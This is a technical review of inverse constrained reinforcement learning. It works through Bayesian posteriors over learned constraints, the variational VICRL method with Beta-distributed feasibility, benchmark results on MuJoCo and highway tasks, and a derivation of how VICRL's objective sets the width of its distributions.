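# Variational, flow-based and ensemble posteriors over neural cost functions

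## What do demonstrations reveal about an unknown constraint?

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer the constraints an expert follows from records of the expert's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, and an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. A reward for arriving quickly is easy to write, but it is harder to specify limits such as how close a car may come to a truck in the rain, or which joint angles a patient with back pain avoids. People respect such limits without stating them, so ICRL takes the reward as given and tries to infer the limits from their behaviour.

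Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the idea with a cartoon of two bridges. The reward favours a quick arrival, and the lower bridge is shorter but has a lion on it. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge. The simulator in which the learner trains has no lion. But a learner that knows the reward can see that the expert accepted a lower reward than it could have had, and can infer that the lower bridge is off limits without learning why.

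Early methods returned a single best constraint, with no indication of how sure the learner should be or what it should believe about places that neither bridge leads to. Other methods return a probability distribution over constraints, so that a robot can take more care where there is little evidence. This only helps if the distribution is wide in the right places, which depend on what demonstrations can reveal.

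### The likelihood and the training loop

The formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, which has states s, actions a, a rule for how each action moves the system to its next state, a reward r(s,a), a cost c(s,a) and a budget. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy earns the most expected reward while keeping its expected total cost within the budget. A budget of zero makes the constraint hard, meaning the policy may never visit a state-action pair with positive cost. Anwar and colleagues work with hard constraints because safety rules and physical limits are often hard.

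In the inverse problem the cost is missing. The learner has everything else, plus the expert data D: N trajectories τ, each a sequence of states and actions, from a policy that is optimal under the true cost. With continuous states nobody can list the forbidden pairs, so a neural network stands in for the list. It takes a state and an action and outputs a feasibility φ(s,a), a number from 0 to 1 for how far the action is allowed there. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set the cost at 1 − φ(s,a). The feasibility of a whole trajectory is the product over its steps,

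φ(τ) = φ(s₁,a₁) × φ(s₂,a₂) × … × φ(s_T,a_T),

and its cost is 1 − φ(τ). The product is strict. One step near zero sinks the trajectory, and small doubts compound: a hundred steps at 0.99 each give 0.37.

To learn φ one needs a model of how the expert chooses. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took over the maximum-entropy model, in which the expert picks among the allowed trajectories with probability proportional to the exponential of total reward. A trajectory that earns one unit more is then e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. For neural feasibilities the likelihood of the data becomes

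p(D | φ) = ∏ᵢ exp(r(τᵢ)) φ(τᵢ) / Z(φ), with Z(φ) = ∫ exp(r(τ)) φ(τ) dτ.

Many versions multiply the reward by a parameter β that sets how close the expert comes to perfect optimisation; here β is 1. In the numerator, φ(τᵢ) rules out any constraint that a demonstration breaks. In the denominator, Z(φ) sums over all the trajectories the expert could have taken, so the likelihood rises when a constraint removes high-reward trajectories that the expert never took. Scobee and Sastry's best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability mass while allowing every demonstration.

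Neural methods climb the gradient of the logarithm. The derivative of log Z(φ) is an average over trajectories that the current model itself would produce, which leaves a difference of two terms:

(1/N) ∇ log p(D | φ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇ log φ(τᵢ) − E[∇ log φ(τ̂)].

The trajectories τ̂ in the second term, called nominal trajectories, come from the learner's own policy, which is best (up to some randomness) under the current φ. The expert term raises feasibility along the demonstrations, and the nominal term lowers it along the learner's current trajectories. The two terms cancel where the learner behaves like the expert.

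Training therefore alternates between the policy and φ. With φ frozen, Anwar and colleagues train a policy to collect reward, with a bonus for randomness and an adjustable penalty that holds its expected cost under a small budget. They then generate nominal trajectories from the policy, update φ with a few gradient steps, and train the policy again against the new φ. Since policy training is the slow part, they reuse old trajectories for several updates of φ, reweighting each step by the ratio of new to old feasibility. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) show the process on a grid in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The learner first runs straight for the goal. Because the expert took a detour, the learner marks part of the straight path as infeasible, tries the next shortest path, and continues until its route matches the expert's.

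Forbidding everything the expert did not do fits the data perfectly. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a regulariser that pulls φ towards 1, to find the fewest constraints that still explain the expert's behaviour.

### A posterior small enough to work by hand

Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior, which is the probability of each possible constraint before any demonstration. Rescaling the result so that it sums to one gives the posterior, the degree of belief in each constraint after seeing the demonstrations. Spread in the posterior that comes from scarce data is epistemic uncertainty. Further demonstrations could remove it, but they cannot remove randomness in the environment. The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions q and p by averaging, over draws from q, the logarithm of q's probability divided by p's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical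 and grows as they differ more.

Now suppose that three routes lead to a goal, with rewards 1, 2 and −3, and that the expert always takes the route of reward 1. Consider one alternative at a time, and give it a prior probability of 0.5 of being forbidden. If the route of reward 2 is forbidden, the expert has only one way to go and takes it with probability 1. If it is open, the expert takes the lesser route with probability e¹/(e¹ + e²) = 0.27. After one demonstration the posterior probability that the better route is forbidden is

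0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.79.

After three demonstrations, the factor of 0.27 is cubed and the posterior reaches 0.98. For the route with reward −3, the same calculation barely changes the posterior, because an expert free to take that route would still decline it 98% of the time.

| Reward of the avoided route | Chance that a free expert takes it | Posterior after 1 demonstration | Posterior after 3 |
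|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| −3 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Treating both alternatives together, with four possible sets of forbidden routes, gives the same figures to two decimals. The expert would have to pass up the unattractive route about 217 times before the posterior probability that it is forbidden reached 0.98. After three demonstrations, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior is 0.60 for the attractive route, out of a possible 0.69, and 0.0004 for the unattractive one. The difference grows as the expert gets better, and in the limit of infinite β, one demonstration establishes that the attractive route, with reward 2, is forbidden, while no number of demonstrations moves the probability for the unattractive route from 0.5.

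Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, give the general formula for one candidate constraint C. If Φ is the chance that an unconstrained demonstrator would break C in one trajectory, then after N demonstrations that respect it the probability of C is

P(C) / [P(C) + (1 − Φ)ᴺ (1 − P(C))].

The printed formula has a minus sign in the denominator where Bayes' rule gives a plus. What the demonstrations reveal depends on Φ. If a demonstrator avoids something that nobody would have done anyway, that is no evidence of a constraint.

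A good posterior should therefore stay near its prior on unattractive routes, but point estimates do not. Pure maximum likelihood forbids the route of reward −3 because doing so raises the likelihood of a demonstration from 0.98 to 1. The convention of minimal constraints instead leaves the route allowed. Yue, Li and Liu (2024) formalize this convention in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They sort state-action pairs by the expert's choices and by reward advantage, which is how much more reward an action brings, including all later steps, than continuing as the expert does. If the expert never takes an action that has a positive advantage, that action must have a higher cost than the expert's own action. An untaken action with no advantage is "non-critical", and the minimal solution gives it no extra cost. In the three-route example, this means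 declaring the bad route safe on the basis of a posterior of 0.51.

Demonstrations may not show whether a low-reward route is allowed, because experts would avoid it either way. This is harmless while the reward stays the same, but people infer constraints largely to reuse them. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) with folding the constraint into a corrected reward. The corrected reward needs less data, but it may fail to keep a policy safe in a new environment, where a transferred constraint does better. If a new task puts a reward of 5 at the end of a route that used to be worth −3, it matters a great deal whether that route is allowed or merely untested.

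Even strong evidence from demonstrations applies to whole trajectories. Suppose the route with reward 2 has two stretches, each with an independent 0.5 chance of being forbidden. After three demonstrations, the probability that at least one stretch is forbidden is 0.99. For either stretch alone it is 0.66, and further demonstrations of the same kind never raise it above two thirds. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) proves a related geometric result for hard constraints. If a system moves at most a distance Δx per time step, the states a learner can be certain are unsafe all lie in the outermost shell of the unsafe set, Δx thick. Any path to the interior must first cross this shell, and the crossing already explains why the expert stayed away. In continuous time the shell shrinks to the boundary. Demonstrations can therefore locate the edge of a forbidden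 region, but beliefs about its interior depend on the prior.

The calculation also depends on assumptions that real data may violate. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) identifies two, that one type of expert produced all the data and that the learner knows the expert's reward completely. The result depends mostly on the second. If the expert actually values the route of reward 2 at −3, the learner computes a belief of 0.98 that the route is forbidden after three avoidances, when only 0.51 is justified. Mistakes by the demonstrator are also a problem, because a single trajectory that violates a hard constraint has likelihood zero under it. Scobee and Sastry note that their method may then infer a less restrictive constraint than the true one.

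### Where the training data are

A neural cost network receives gradients at the states and actions in its training batches, rather than carrying out this calculation route by route. These gradients divide the space into three regions.

In the region the expert data cover, the expert term raises feasibility. Nominal trajectories also pass through this region, because a partly trained learner shares much of its route with the expert, and their term lowers it. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that these conflicting updates slow training and can lead the network to misclassify safe states. Still, conclusions about the constraint are best supported here, because an expert who obeys a hard constraint never does what it forbids.

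In states that only nominal trajectories visit, training pushes feasibility down, and only the regulariser opposes it. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) trains its constraint as a classifier that separates the states the learned policy visits from those the expert visits. Because the learner seeks reward, the states it visits and the expert avoids tend to lead to high reward, so this region corresponds roughly to the route of reward 2. The correspondence depends on the quality of the learner, since a poor policy also visits low-reward states, and the classifier lowers their feasibility too. It also depends on having the extra trajectories. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, observe that ICRL relies on additional behaviour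 data to cover states away from the expert's, and that collecting this data may violate the constraint being learned. Their alternative fits a dynamics model to the expert data and uses it to generate reward-improving variations near the demonstrations, which serve as examples of forbidden behaviour.

Neither the expert nor the learner visits the rest of the space. Neither term of the gradient has samples there, and neither does the regulariser in Anwar and colleagues' method, which averages over the same two sets of trajectories. The network still outputs a value for every state and action, which depends on its initial weights and on how updates elsewhere changed the shared weights. The exact posterior would usually stay close to the prior here. This region includes the unattractive routes and, once the learner has stopped crossing a forbidden edge, much of the interior behind it. The region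 also changes during training. When φ bars a place that the first policy explored, that place drops out of the batches, and later updates can change its value with no data to correct it.

### Why the exact posterior stays in small grids

With three routes, a pocket calculator is enough to compute the posterior. A ten-by-ten grid in which any cell may be forbidden has 2¹⁰⁰ candidate constraint sets, about 10³⁰. Stocking and colleagues, who consider 100 such cells for a pendulum, note that probabilities over all possible constraints quickly become intractable. Sampling avoids enumerating every set. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, infer a full posterior over constraints with Markov chain Monte Carlo. The sampler proposes a small change to the current constraint, computes how much more or less probable the changed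 version is, and accepts or rejects it accordingly. The constraints it passes through form a sample from the posterior.

Computing how much more or less probable each proposal is requires solving the planning problem again, because each proposal changes Z(φ). On a small grid, this is a quick table computation. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which concerns posteriors over rewards, draws 1,000 samples after 100 warm-up steps for a gridworld with 50 steps of demonstration. PolicyWalk, the sampler it builds on, is restricted to small finite spaces of this kind, but the new method also ran on three simulated control tasks with continuous states.

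For a neural constraint in a robot simulator, however, a reinforcement-learning run replaces each table computation, so a thousand samples would take at least a thousand runs. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, already list heavy computation and instability among the faults of constraint-inference algorithms in general. The space to sample is also far larger. A modest network with 24 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,825 weights, and swapping two hidden units in the same layer leaves the function unchanged, so the posterior over weights has an enormous number of equivalent peaks.

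In the benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues call the true posterior intractable for high-dimensional inputs and instead fit a tractable approximate posterior, a Beta distribution over φ at each state and action. Others put distributions on network weights, or train several networks and compare them. One can check such approximations against an exact or closely sampled reference posterior in a small grid, but this is mostly infeasible on a robot task.

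### The usual test bed

On larger tasks, researchers can check only behaviour, and they commonly use the benchmark that Liu and colleagues built. It has five robot-control tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo, each with part of the track blocked off, and two driving tasks based on HighD, a set of vehicle trajectories that drones recorded over German highways.

| Task | Observed quantities | Action dimensions | True constraint |
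|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked Half-Cheetah | 18 | 6 | x-coordinate ≥ −3 |
| Blocked Ant | 113 | 8 | x-coordinate ≥ −3 |
| Biased Pendulum | 4 | 1 | x-coordinate ≥ −0.015 |
| Blocked Walker | 18 | 6 | x-coordinate ≥ −3 |
| Blocked Swimmer | 10 | 2 | x-coordinate ≤ 0.5 |
| HighD speed | 76 | 2 | speed ≤ 40 m/s |
| HighD distance | 76 | 2 | gap to other cars ≥ 20 m |

The experts are trained agents. Nobody knows the exact constraints of a human driver, so Liu and colleagues gave an agent the true constraint, trained it with a standard constrained algorithm and recorded what it did. An ICRL method learns a cost from the recordings, without access to the constraint, and trains a policy on that cost. The policy is scored on its violation rate, which is the probability that it breaks the true constraint in a trajectory, and its feasible reward, which is the reward it collects before any violation.

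Violation rates and feasible rewards have to be read together, because a car that achieves very little also breaks few rules. On the two HighD tasks, GACL, a method that penalizes suspect actions directly in the reward, had the lowest violation rates, 14% and 19%, but its feasible rewards were −19.3 and −17.0. A plain maximum-entropy learner had feasible rewards of about 1.0 and 2.2 but broke the constraints in 31% and 41% of runs.

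Both scores measure the policy rather than the posterior, so a cost network can be confidently wrong about every state its policy never enters without lowering either score. Liu and colleagues also set the MuJoCo thresholds by experiment so that the constraints would "matter", meaning that an agent unaware of them breaks them to earn more. Each task therefore has a forbidden route of reward 2, but the benchmark barely tests forbidden routes of reward −3, where a calibrated posterior would still be close to its prior.

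## How does variational inference learn a Beta distribution over feasibility?

The benchmark paper also introduces a new method, Variational ICRL (VICRL). Liu and colleagues kept the alternating training loop of the earlier neural methods but replaced the single feasibility value φ(s,a) with a probability distribution over it. VICRL uses the distribution's mean where the earlier methods used the single value, and the spread is meant to represent the uncertainty.

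### A network with two outputs

They chose the Beta distribution, a standard model for an unknown quantity between 0 and 1. It has two positive parameters, α and β (this β has nothing to do with the reward multiplier in the expert model), and its density at φ is proportional to

φ^(α−1) × (1 − φ)^(β−1).

A Beta(α, β) distribution has mean α/(α+β) and variance αβ / [(α+β)²(α+β+1)]. For a fixed mean, a larger concentration, α + β, gives a narrower distribution.

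| Distribution | Shape | Mean | Standard deviation | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | flat from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 2 |
| Beta(2,1) | straight line, zero at φ = 0 and highest at φ = 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 3 |
| Beta(20,2) | narrow hump with its peak at 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 22 |

The parameters can also be read as counts. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), α − 1 is the number of feasible data points and β − 1 is the number of infeasible ones. Beta(1,1) then stands for no data, Beta(2,1) for one feasible point, and Beta(20,2) for 19 feasible points and one infeasible point.

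VICRL doesn't count observations, though. A network with three hidden layers of 64 units takes in the state and action and outputs two numbers, and the softplus function log(1 + eˣ) makes each one positive. Gradient descent on the network therefore determines the concentration. The resulting Beta parameters can also fall below 1, where the count interpretation breaks down. For example, raw outputs of zero give Beta(0.69, 0.69), which has a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.32, and a density that is highest at the two ends, "certainly allowed" and "certainly forbidden".

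A Beta distribution describes how one unit of probability is split between two classes, feasible and infeasible, and the Dirichlet distribution generalizes this to K classes. The Dirichlet has one parameter αₖ per class. Its density over the shares φₖ is proportional to the product of the terms φₖ^(αₖ−1), and the mean share of class k is αₖ divided by the sum of all the parameters. For example, if a driver's lane changes are sorted into allowed, allowed only at low speed, and forbidden, a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 6, 3 and 1 gives these classes mean shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. VICRL uses only two classes, but its training objective includes a formula from the Dirichlet variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into such shares.

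### The evidence lower bound

Ideally one would choose the approximate posterior q that has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the exact posterior. That divergence cannot be computed directly, because the exact posterior contains the evidence p(D), the likelihood of the demonstrations averaged over every possible constraint. Variational inference gets round this with an identity:

log p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q(φ|D) ‖ p(φ|D)),

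where ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(D|φ)] − KL(q(φ|D) ‖ p(φ)).

The left side does not depend on q, so increasing the first term on the right reduces by the same amount the second term, which is the unwanted divergence between q and the posterior. A divergence is never negative, so the first term never exceeds log p(D), which is why it is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). For a given q, computing it requires only the likelihood and the prior.

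The three-route example is small enough to check this by hand. The avoided route has reward 2 and a prior probability of 0.5 of being forbidden, and q is the approximate posterior probability that it is forbidden. One demonstration has a log-likelihood of 0 if the route is forbidden and of log 0.27 = −1.31 if it is open. The bound is then −1.31 × (1 − q), minus the divergence of q from 0.5. Ignoring the demonstration and staying at q = 0.5 gives −0.66. Moving to q = 0.99 fits the demonstration almost perfectly, but the divergence from the prior is so large that the bound is only −0.65. The maximum is −0.45, at q = 0.79. This is the exact posterior from the earlier calculation, so the bound there equals the log evidence.

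In this example, q could match the exact posterior. VICRL restricts q to a Beta distribution at each state-action pair and estimates the expected log-likelihood from samples. For each pair in a batch, it draws φ from the current distribution. The expert and nominal terms then act on log φ just as they do with a single feasibility value. The gradient must pass through the random draw to reach α and β, which is possible because we can write a Beta draw as a differentiable function of the two parameters and independent noise.

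An early version of the paper departs from the derivation here, perhaps by mistake. Its nominal term is the logarithm of the summed feasibilities, but the likelihood requires the sum of their logarithms. If implemented as printed, the term would push down much more weakly on a long trajectory, because it divides each step's contribution by the total over all steps.

### The price of leaving the prior

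The second part of the bound has a closed form when both distributions are Betas. With prior parameters α₀ and β₀ it is

KL = log[Γ(α+β) / Γ(α₀+β₀)] + log[Γ(α₀)Γ(β₀) / (Γ(α)Γ(β))] + (α − α₀)[ψ(α) − ψ(α+β)] + (β − β₀)[ψ(β) − ψ(α+β)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers, and ψ is the derivative of its logarithm. This is the formula from the Dirichlet autoencoder with K = 2. The KL divergence from a flat Beta(1,1) prior is 0.19 for Beta(2,1) and 1.54 for Beta(20,2). With a prior whose mean is close to 1, the KL term plays the same role as the regulariser that Anwar and colleagues used to keep the learned constraint small.

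The bound contains one divergence between two distributions over whole constraints. Liu and colleagues replace it with a sum of Beta divergences, one for each state-action pair in the data, citing simplicity and easy mini-batch gradients. The sum treats every pair as a separate unknown. Suppose two neighbouring states are so alike that they must have the same feasibility. Moving the distribution over that shared value from Beta(1,1) to Beta(20,2) should give a divergence of 1.54, but the sum counts it twice and gives 3.08. The Half-Cheetah demonstrations consist of 50 trajectories of up to 1,000 steps, so the sum can have 50,000 terms, many of them for nearly identical states. It has no terms for pairs outside the data, which affects the variance there.

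### How the policy uses the samples

The cost of a state-action pair is one minus the sampled feasibility. The policy learner, PPO-Lagrange, combines a common reinforcement-learning algorithm (proximal policy optimization) with a price on cost. It looks for a policy that maximizes

E[Σ γᵗ r(s_t,a_t)] + H(π) − λ (E[Σ γᵗ (1 − φ(s_t,a_t))] − ε),

where γ discounts later steps, H(π) is a bonus for randomness, ε is the cost budget and λ is the price. When the policy overspends, the algorithm raises λ, and when it stays under budget λ falls.

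The cost enters this objective only as an average, and the average of 1 − φ under a Beta distribution is β/(α+β), regardless of the concentration. A state-action pair with Beta(20,2) and one with Beta(200,20) both have an average cost of 0.09, though the second distribution is about three times narrower. Sampling adds noise to the cost signal, but it doesn't give an uncertain pair a higher average cost than a well-understood one with the same mean.

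### Results on the benchmark

Liu and colleagues compared VICRL with GACL and two other baselines. MECL uses the same maximum-entropy likelihood with a single feasibility value, and BC2L trains a binary classifier to tell expert data from the learner's. All four had the same network sizes and batch sizes. Each method ran with five random seeds on the robot tasks and three on the highway tasks, and the main results table averages over 100 test runs (the appendix tables give 50 for the same numbers). MECL is the closest thing to VICRL without a distribution:

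| Task | Violation rate, VICRL | Violation rate, MECL | Feasible reward, VICRL | Feasible reward, MECL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked Half-Cheetah | 0% | 40% | 3,806 | 3,025 |
| Blocked Ant | 2% | 0% | 13,670 | 8,546 |
| Biased Pendulum | 39% | 73% | 6.64 | 1.02 |
| Blocked Walker | 7% | 19% | 93 | 127 |
| Blocked Swimmer | 59% | 88% | 191 | 64 |
| HighD speed | 24% | 31% | −0.90 | 0.97 |
| HighD distance | 31% | 41% | 4.60 | 2.15 |

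VICRL had the lower violation rate on six of the seven tasks, and on Ant, the seventh, it earned far more reward. MECL earned more reward than VICRL on Walker and the highway speed task, and GACL beat both methods on Swimmer, with a 42% violation rate and a feasible reward of 578. On Half-Cheetah, GACL also had no violations, and its reward of 3,478 was not far below VICRL's.

Some of the better results are still poor in absolute terms. A swimmer policy, for example, violates the constraint in 59% of its runs. On the pendulum task, the cart earns 0.1 per step on the right and up to 1 per step on the left, for at most 100 steps, and the constraint stops it going too far left. VICRL averaged 6.64, while a cart that simply balanced on the right would collect 10 and one that found the exact threshold would collect nearly 100.

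The statistics are also weaker than they look. The paper's significance test compares 100 test runs of the models from one seed, and the reported p-value is the average over seeds. This tests whether two trained policies behave differently, but gives little evidence about whether retraining would change their order. The appendix gives a spread for each violation rate, such as 0.59 ± 0.23 on Swimmer. These are probably not spreads between seeds, because on Swimmer and the other robot tasks they are close to the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome, which for Swimmer is 0.59 × 0.41 = 0.24. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference between 39% and 73% on the pendulum is training luck, although luck is less likely to explain a gap as large as the one on Half-Cheetah.

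### Bad experts, noisy physics and small grids

Liu and colleagues tested how demonstrators' mistakes affect the methods by mixing random actions into the expert's behaviour on Half-Cheetah until 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations broke the true constraint. As that share grew, violation rates rose and feasible rewards fell, most of all for GACL and BC2L. MECL, which learns a point estimate of feasibility, was the most robust, though its performance also dropped sharply at 80%. Learning a distribution over feasibility evidently didn't help VICRL discount bad data.

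They also added random noise to the simulator's physics at every step, at scales of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The methods still worked until the noise reached about 0.1. Moderate noise lowered the violation rates of the two deterministic methods, MECL and BC2L. The paper's explanation is that noisy signals led these methods to learn a more restrictive constraint.

The early version of the paper, which calls the method VCIRL, introduced the distribution to handle stochastic dynamics. The abstract of the version Liu and colleagues published at a 2023 conference instead describes a posterior over candidate constraints, which represents epistemic uncertainty. Later classifications also treat the uncertainty as epistemic. Liu and colleagues' survey lists the method among those for demonstrations that cover only part of the environment, and Xu and Liu's *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse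 Constrained Reinforcement Learning* credits it with handling epistemic uncertainty but not the randomness of the environment. The equations do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because the network has a single concentration and anything that affects training can change it.

On a small grid, one can examine the learned constraint directly. The benchmark includes a seven-by-seven grid with four layouts of forbidden cells, where exact policy iteration replaces the policy learner. BC2L, MECL and VICRL all learned policies that matched the expert's well. In most layouts, however, they recovered a larger set of forbidden cells than the true one, despite the terms in MECL and VICRL that are supposed to keep it small. The learned constraints were thus mostly too conservative, but this was not apparent from the policies. Comparing each learned map with the true one tests accuracy, but testing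 the posterior would require comparing its probabilities with exact ones, and a seven-by-seven grid would be a natural place to start.

### Does the distribution deserve the credit?

Liu and colleagues attribute VICRL's lower violation rates to the distribution. They argue that it captures uncertainty about the constraint and that the agent becomes conservative because it has to satisfy all the sampled constraints. The first claim is plausible, but the second is hard to reconcile with the policy objective, which averages the sampled costs and so depends on the mean of each Beta distribution and not on its width.

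The width of the Beta distribution could still affect what the network learns, because the logarithm in the likelihood penalizes low draws of φ more than it rewards high ones. But other differences from MECL could also explain the results. VICRL has a Beta prior where MECL has a simpler regularizer, and its training signal is noisier. The noise experiment in the VICRL paper suggests that noise alone can make a learned constraint stricter. The policy learner could also matter, because Lagrangian methods are sensitive to the multiplier's initial value and learning rate. The paper cautions that even a cost function that matched the truth might not lead to the expert's policy.

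An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the prior and training procedure but replacing each sampled feasibility with the distribution's mean, or by fixing the concentration. The paper has no such ablation.

The closest it comes is an appendix figure of the learned constraints on the five robot tasks. It plots the learned cost against the coordinate that defines the true constraint, along with samples from the distribution and a histogram of the states the policy visited. The caption labels one column VICRL-RS and the other VICRL-VaR, and neither label is defined anywhere in the paper. RS presumably stands for random sampling, the procedure described above. VaR is the usual abbreviation for value at risk, a term from finance for a loss that one exceeds only with some small, chosen probability. A value-at-risk cost would take a pessimistic point of the distribution in place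 of a random one, and then the width would count:

| Distribution | Mean cost | Cost exceeded with 5% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Beta(2,1) | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Beta(20,2) | 0.09 | 0.21 |

Under such a rule, a policy would be penalised more for entering places where the network is unsure, which is the behaviour the paper describes. The paper does not state the probability level used, and its results table has a single row for VICRL, so the two variants can't be compared on violations or reward.

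### VICRL as a baseline

The most detailed later test is in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026). It uses Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must avoid hazards, with 40 demonstrations per task from a person steering with a keyboard. The paper's own method, SafeQIL, limits the value it assigns to states unlike the demonstrated ones, rather than using an explicit constraint. Papadopoulos and Vouros tried nine settings for VICRL on the first task and chose the best, then ran three seeds with 40 test episodes each. Lower cost means fewer safety violations, and the human demonstrator's cost was zero throughout. The unconstrained agent in the table is soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that ignores safety.

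| Task | Cost, unconstrained agent | Cost, VICRL | Reward, VICRL | Reward, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 49 | 63 | 21.87 | 11.39 |
| Point Circle | 392 | 5 | 26.29 | 24.28 |
| Car Button | 299 | 35 | −14.12 | 14.11 |
| Car Push | 245 | 56 | −9.05 | 7.46 |

On Point Circle, where the only hazards are boundaries, VICRL was the safest method and earned slightly more reward than the human. Point Circle is also the task most like the benchmark's own robot tasks, which block off part of the track. VICRL did nothing useful on Point Goal, which has several obstacles, even though it was tuned on that task. On the two car tasks, it kept costs low by failing them. Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that VICRL tends to constrain the policy until the task fails. They attribute such behaviour in this family of methods partly to the strict product of feasibilities over a trajectory's steps.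 They also describe the opposite failure, in which a trajectory's reward is so high that a feasibility of about 0.5 does not deter the agent.

Their comparison with a point-estimate ICRL method is fairer than the original in one respect, because they also ran that method with VICRL's best settings. Its cost was then 34 on Point Circle and 146 on Car Button, against VICRL's 5 and 35, and VICRL also had a lower cost on Car Push. The ranking from the 2022 benchmark therefore mostly holds on new tasks with human data, though the Car Push result is weak evidence, with three seeds and a standard deviation of 71 on the cost. It is still unclear whether the advantage comes from the distribution itself or from the prior and the noise that come with it.

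An experiment in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (October 2026) compares the optimality-based part of the paper's method with BC2L, MECL and GACL on Half-Cheetah, a task from the original benchmark, but leaves out VICRL. The optimality-based method used only the expert demonstrations, while the baselines could also interact with the simulator. It had fewer violations and more feasible reward than BC2L and MECL and was about level with GACL, which had tied with VICRL on violations for that task in the 2022 results.

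## Does the Beta variance grow where there are no demonstrations?

Liu and colleagues did not measure whether VICRL's Beta distributions are narrow where the expert has been and wide elsewhere. Their appendix figure shows sampled costs, but they report no widths. They also don't calculate which widths their objective rewards, but it is simple enough that we derive them here from the paper's equations.

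It assumes that the nominal trajectories stay fixed, as they do while the constraint network takes a gradient step. It also assumes that each state-action pair has its own freely chosen α and β, whereas in a real network all pairs share the same weights.

Suppose a pair occurs n times in the expert data and m times in an equal number of nominal trajectories. Its share of the objective is

(n − m) E_q[log φ] − k KL(q ‖ p₀),

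where p₀ = Beta(α₀, β₀) is the prior and k is the number of times the pair appears in the sum of divergences. Dividing by k leaves an expected logarithm minus one divergence. The distribution that maximizes this is proportional to p₀(φ) multiplied by φ raised to the power (n − m)/k, so

q* = Beta(α₀ + (n − m)/k, β₀),

provided that the first parameter is positive.

The value of k depends on which pairs the sum covers, and the paper is ambiguous about this. The sum is over a data set D, but the expert data are written D_e elsewhere. If D means the expert data, k = n. If it also includes the nominal trajectories, k = n + m. The GitHub user Jasonxu1225 has released code for Xu and Liu's later paper, *Uncertainty-aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, that builds on the benchmark code and includes VICRL. The README gives the training command but neither the prior nor the pairs that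 the divergence covers, so anyone reusing VICRL would need to look for both in the source files.

### Where the expert went

For a pair that only the expert visits, m = 0 and k = n under either reading, so the optimum is Beta(α₀ + 1, β₀), which does not depend on n. With a uniform prior this is Beta(2,1), with mean 0.67 and standard deviation 0.24, whether the expert went there once or a thousand times. The sum includes the divergence from the prior once per data point, so the prior never loses influence. With a single divergence for the pair, 100 appearances would give Beta(101,1), with mean 0.99 and standard deviation 0.01. Even that is too wide for a hard constraint, since one demonstration by a faultless expert proves that the pair is allowed.

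So the variance is overstated here, and more data doesn't reduce it. The mean is also off. A robot that stayed exactly where the expert went for 1,000 steps would accumulate an expected cost of 333, which exceeds any small budget. A prior with a mean near 1 would fix this but cause another problem in the region that only the learner visits.

The distribution becomes even wider when imitation succeeds. When the learner visits a pair as often as the expert does, n − m is zero and the optimum is the prior. The approximation is not the only cause. The likelihood only compares trajectories with each other, so halving the feasibility of every trajectory doesn't change it, because the factor cancels between the numerator and Z(φ). The prior therefore determines the overall level of soft feasibilities, even in an exact calculation.

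### Where only the learner went

Now let n = 0, and suppose first that the divergence does cover nominal pairs. Each visit contributes −E_q[log φ] minus one divergence. With a uniform prior and q = Beta(α, 1), the first part is 1/α and the divergence is log α − 1 + 1/α. The difference is

1 − log α,

which increases without limit as α goes to 0. There is no optimum. The distribution slides towards a spike at φ = 0, which means "certainly forbidden". At α = 0.1 the mean feasibility is 0.09 and the standard deviation 0.20. At α = 0.01 they are 0.01 and 0.07. VICRL's softplus output doesn't slow the slide, because for a strongly negative raw output x, α is about eˣ and the objective is about 1 − x. The slope stays constant however far the collapse has gone.

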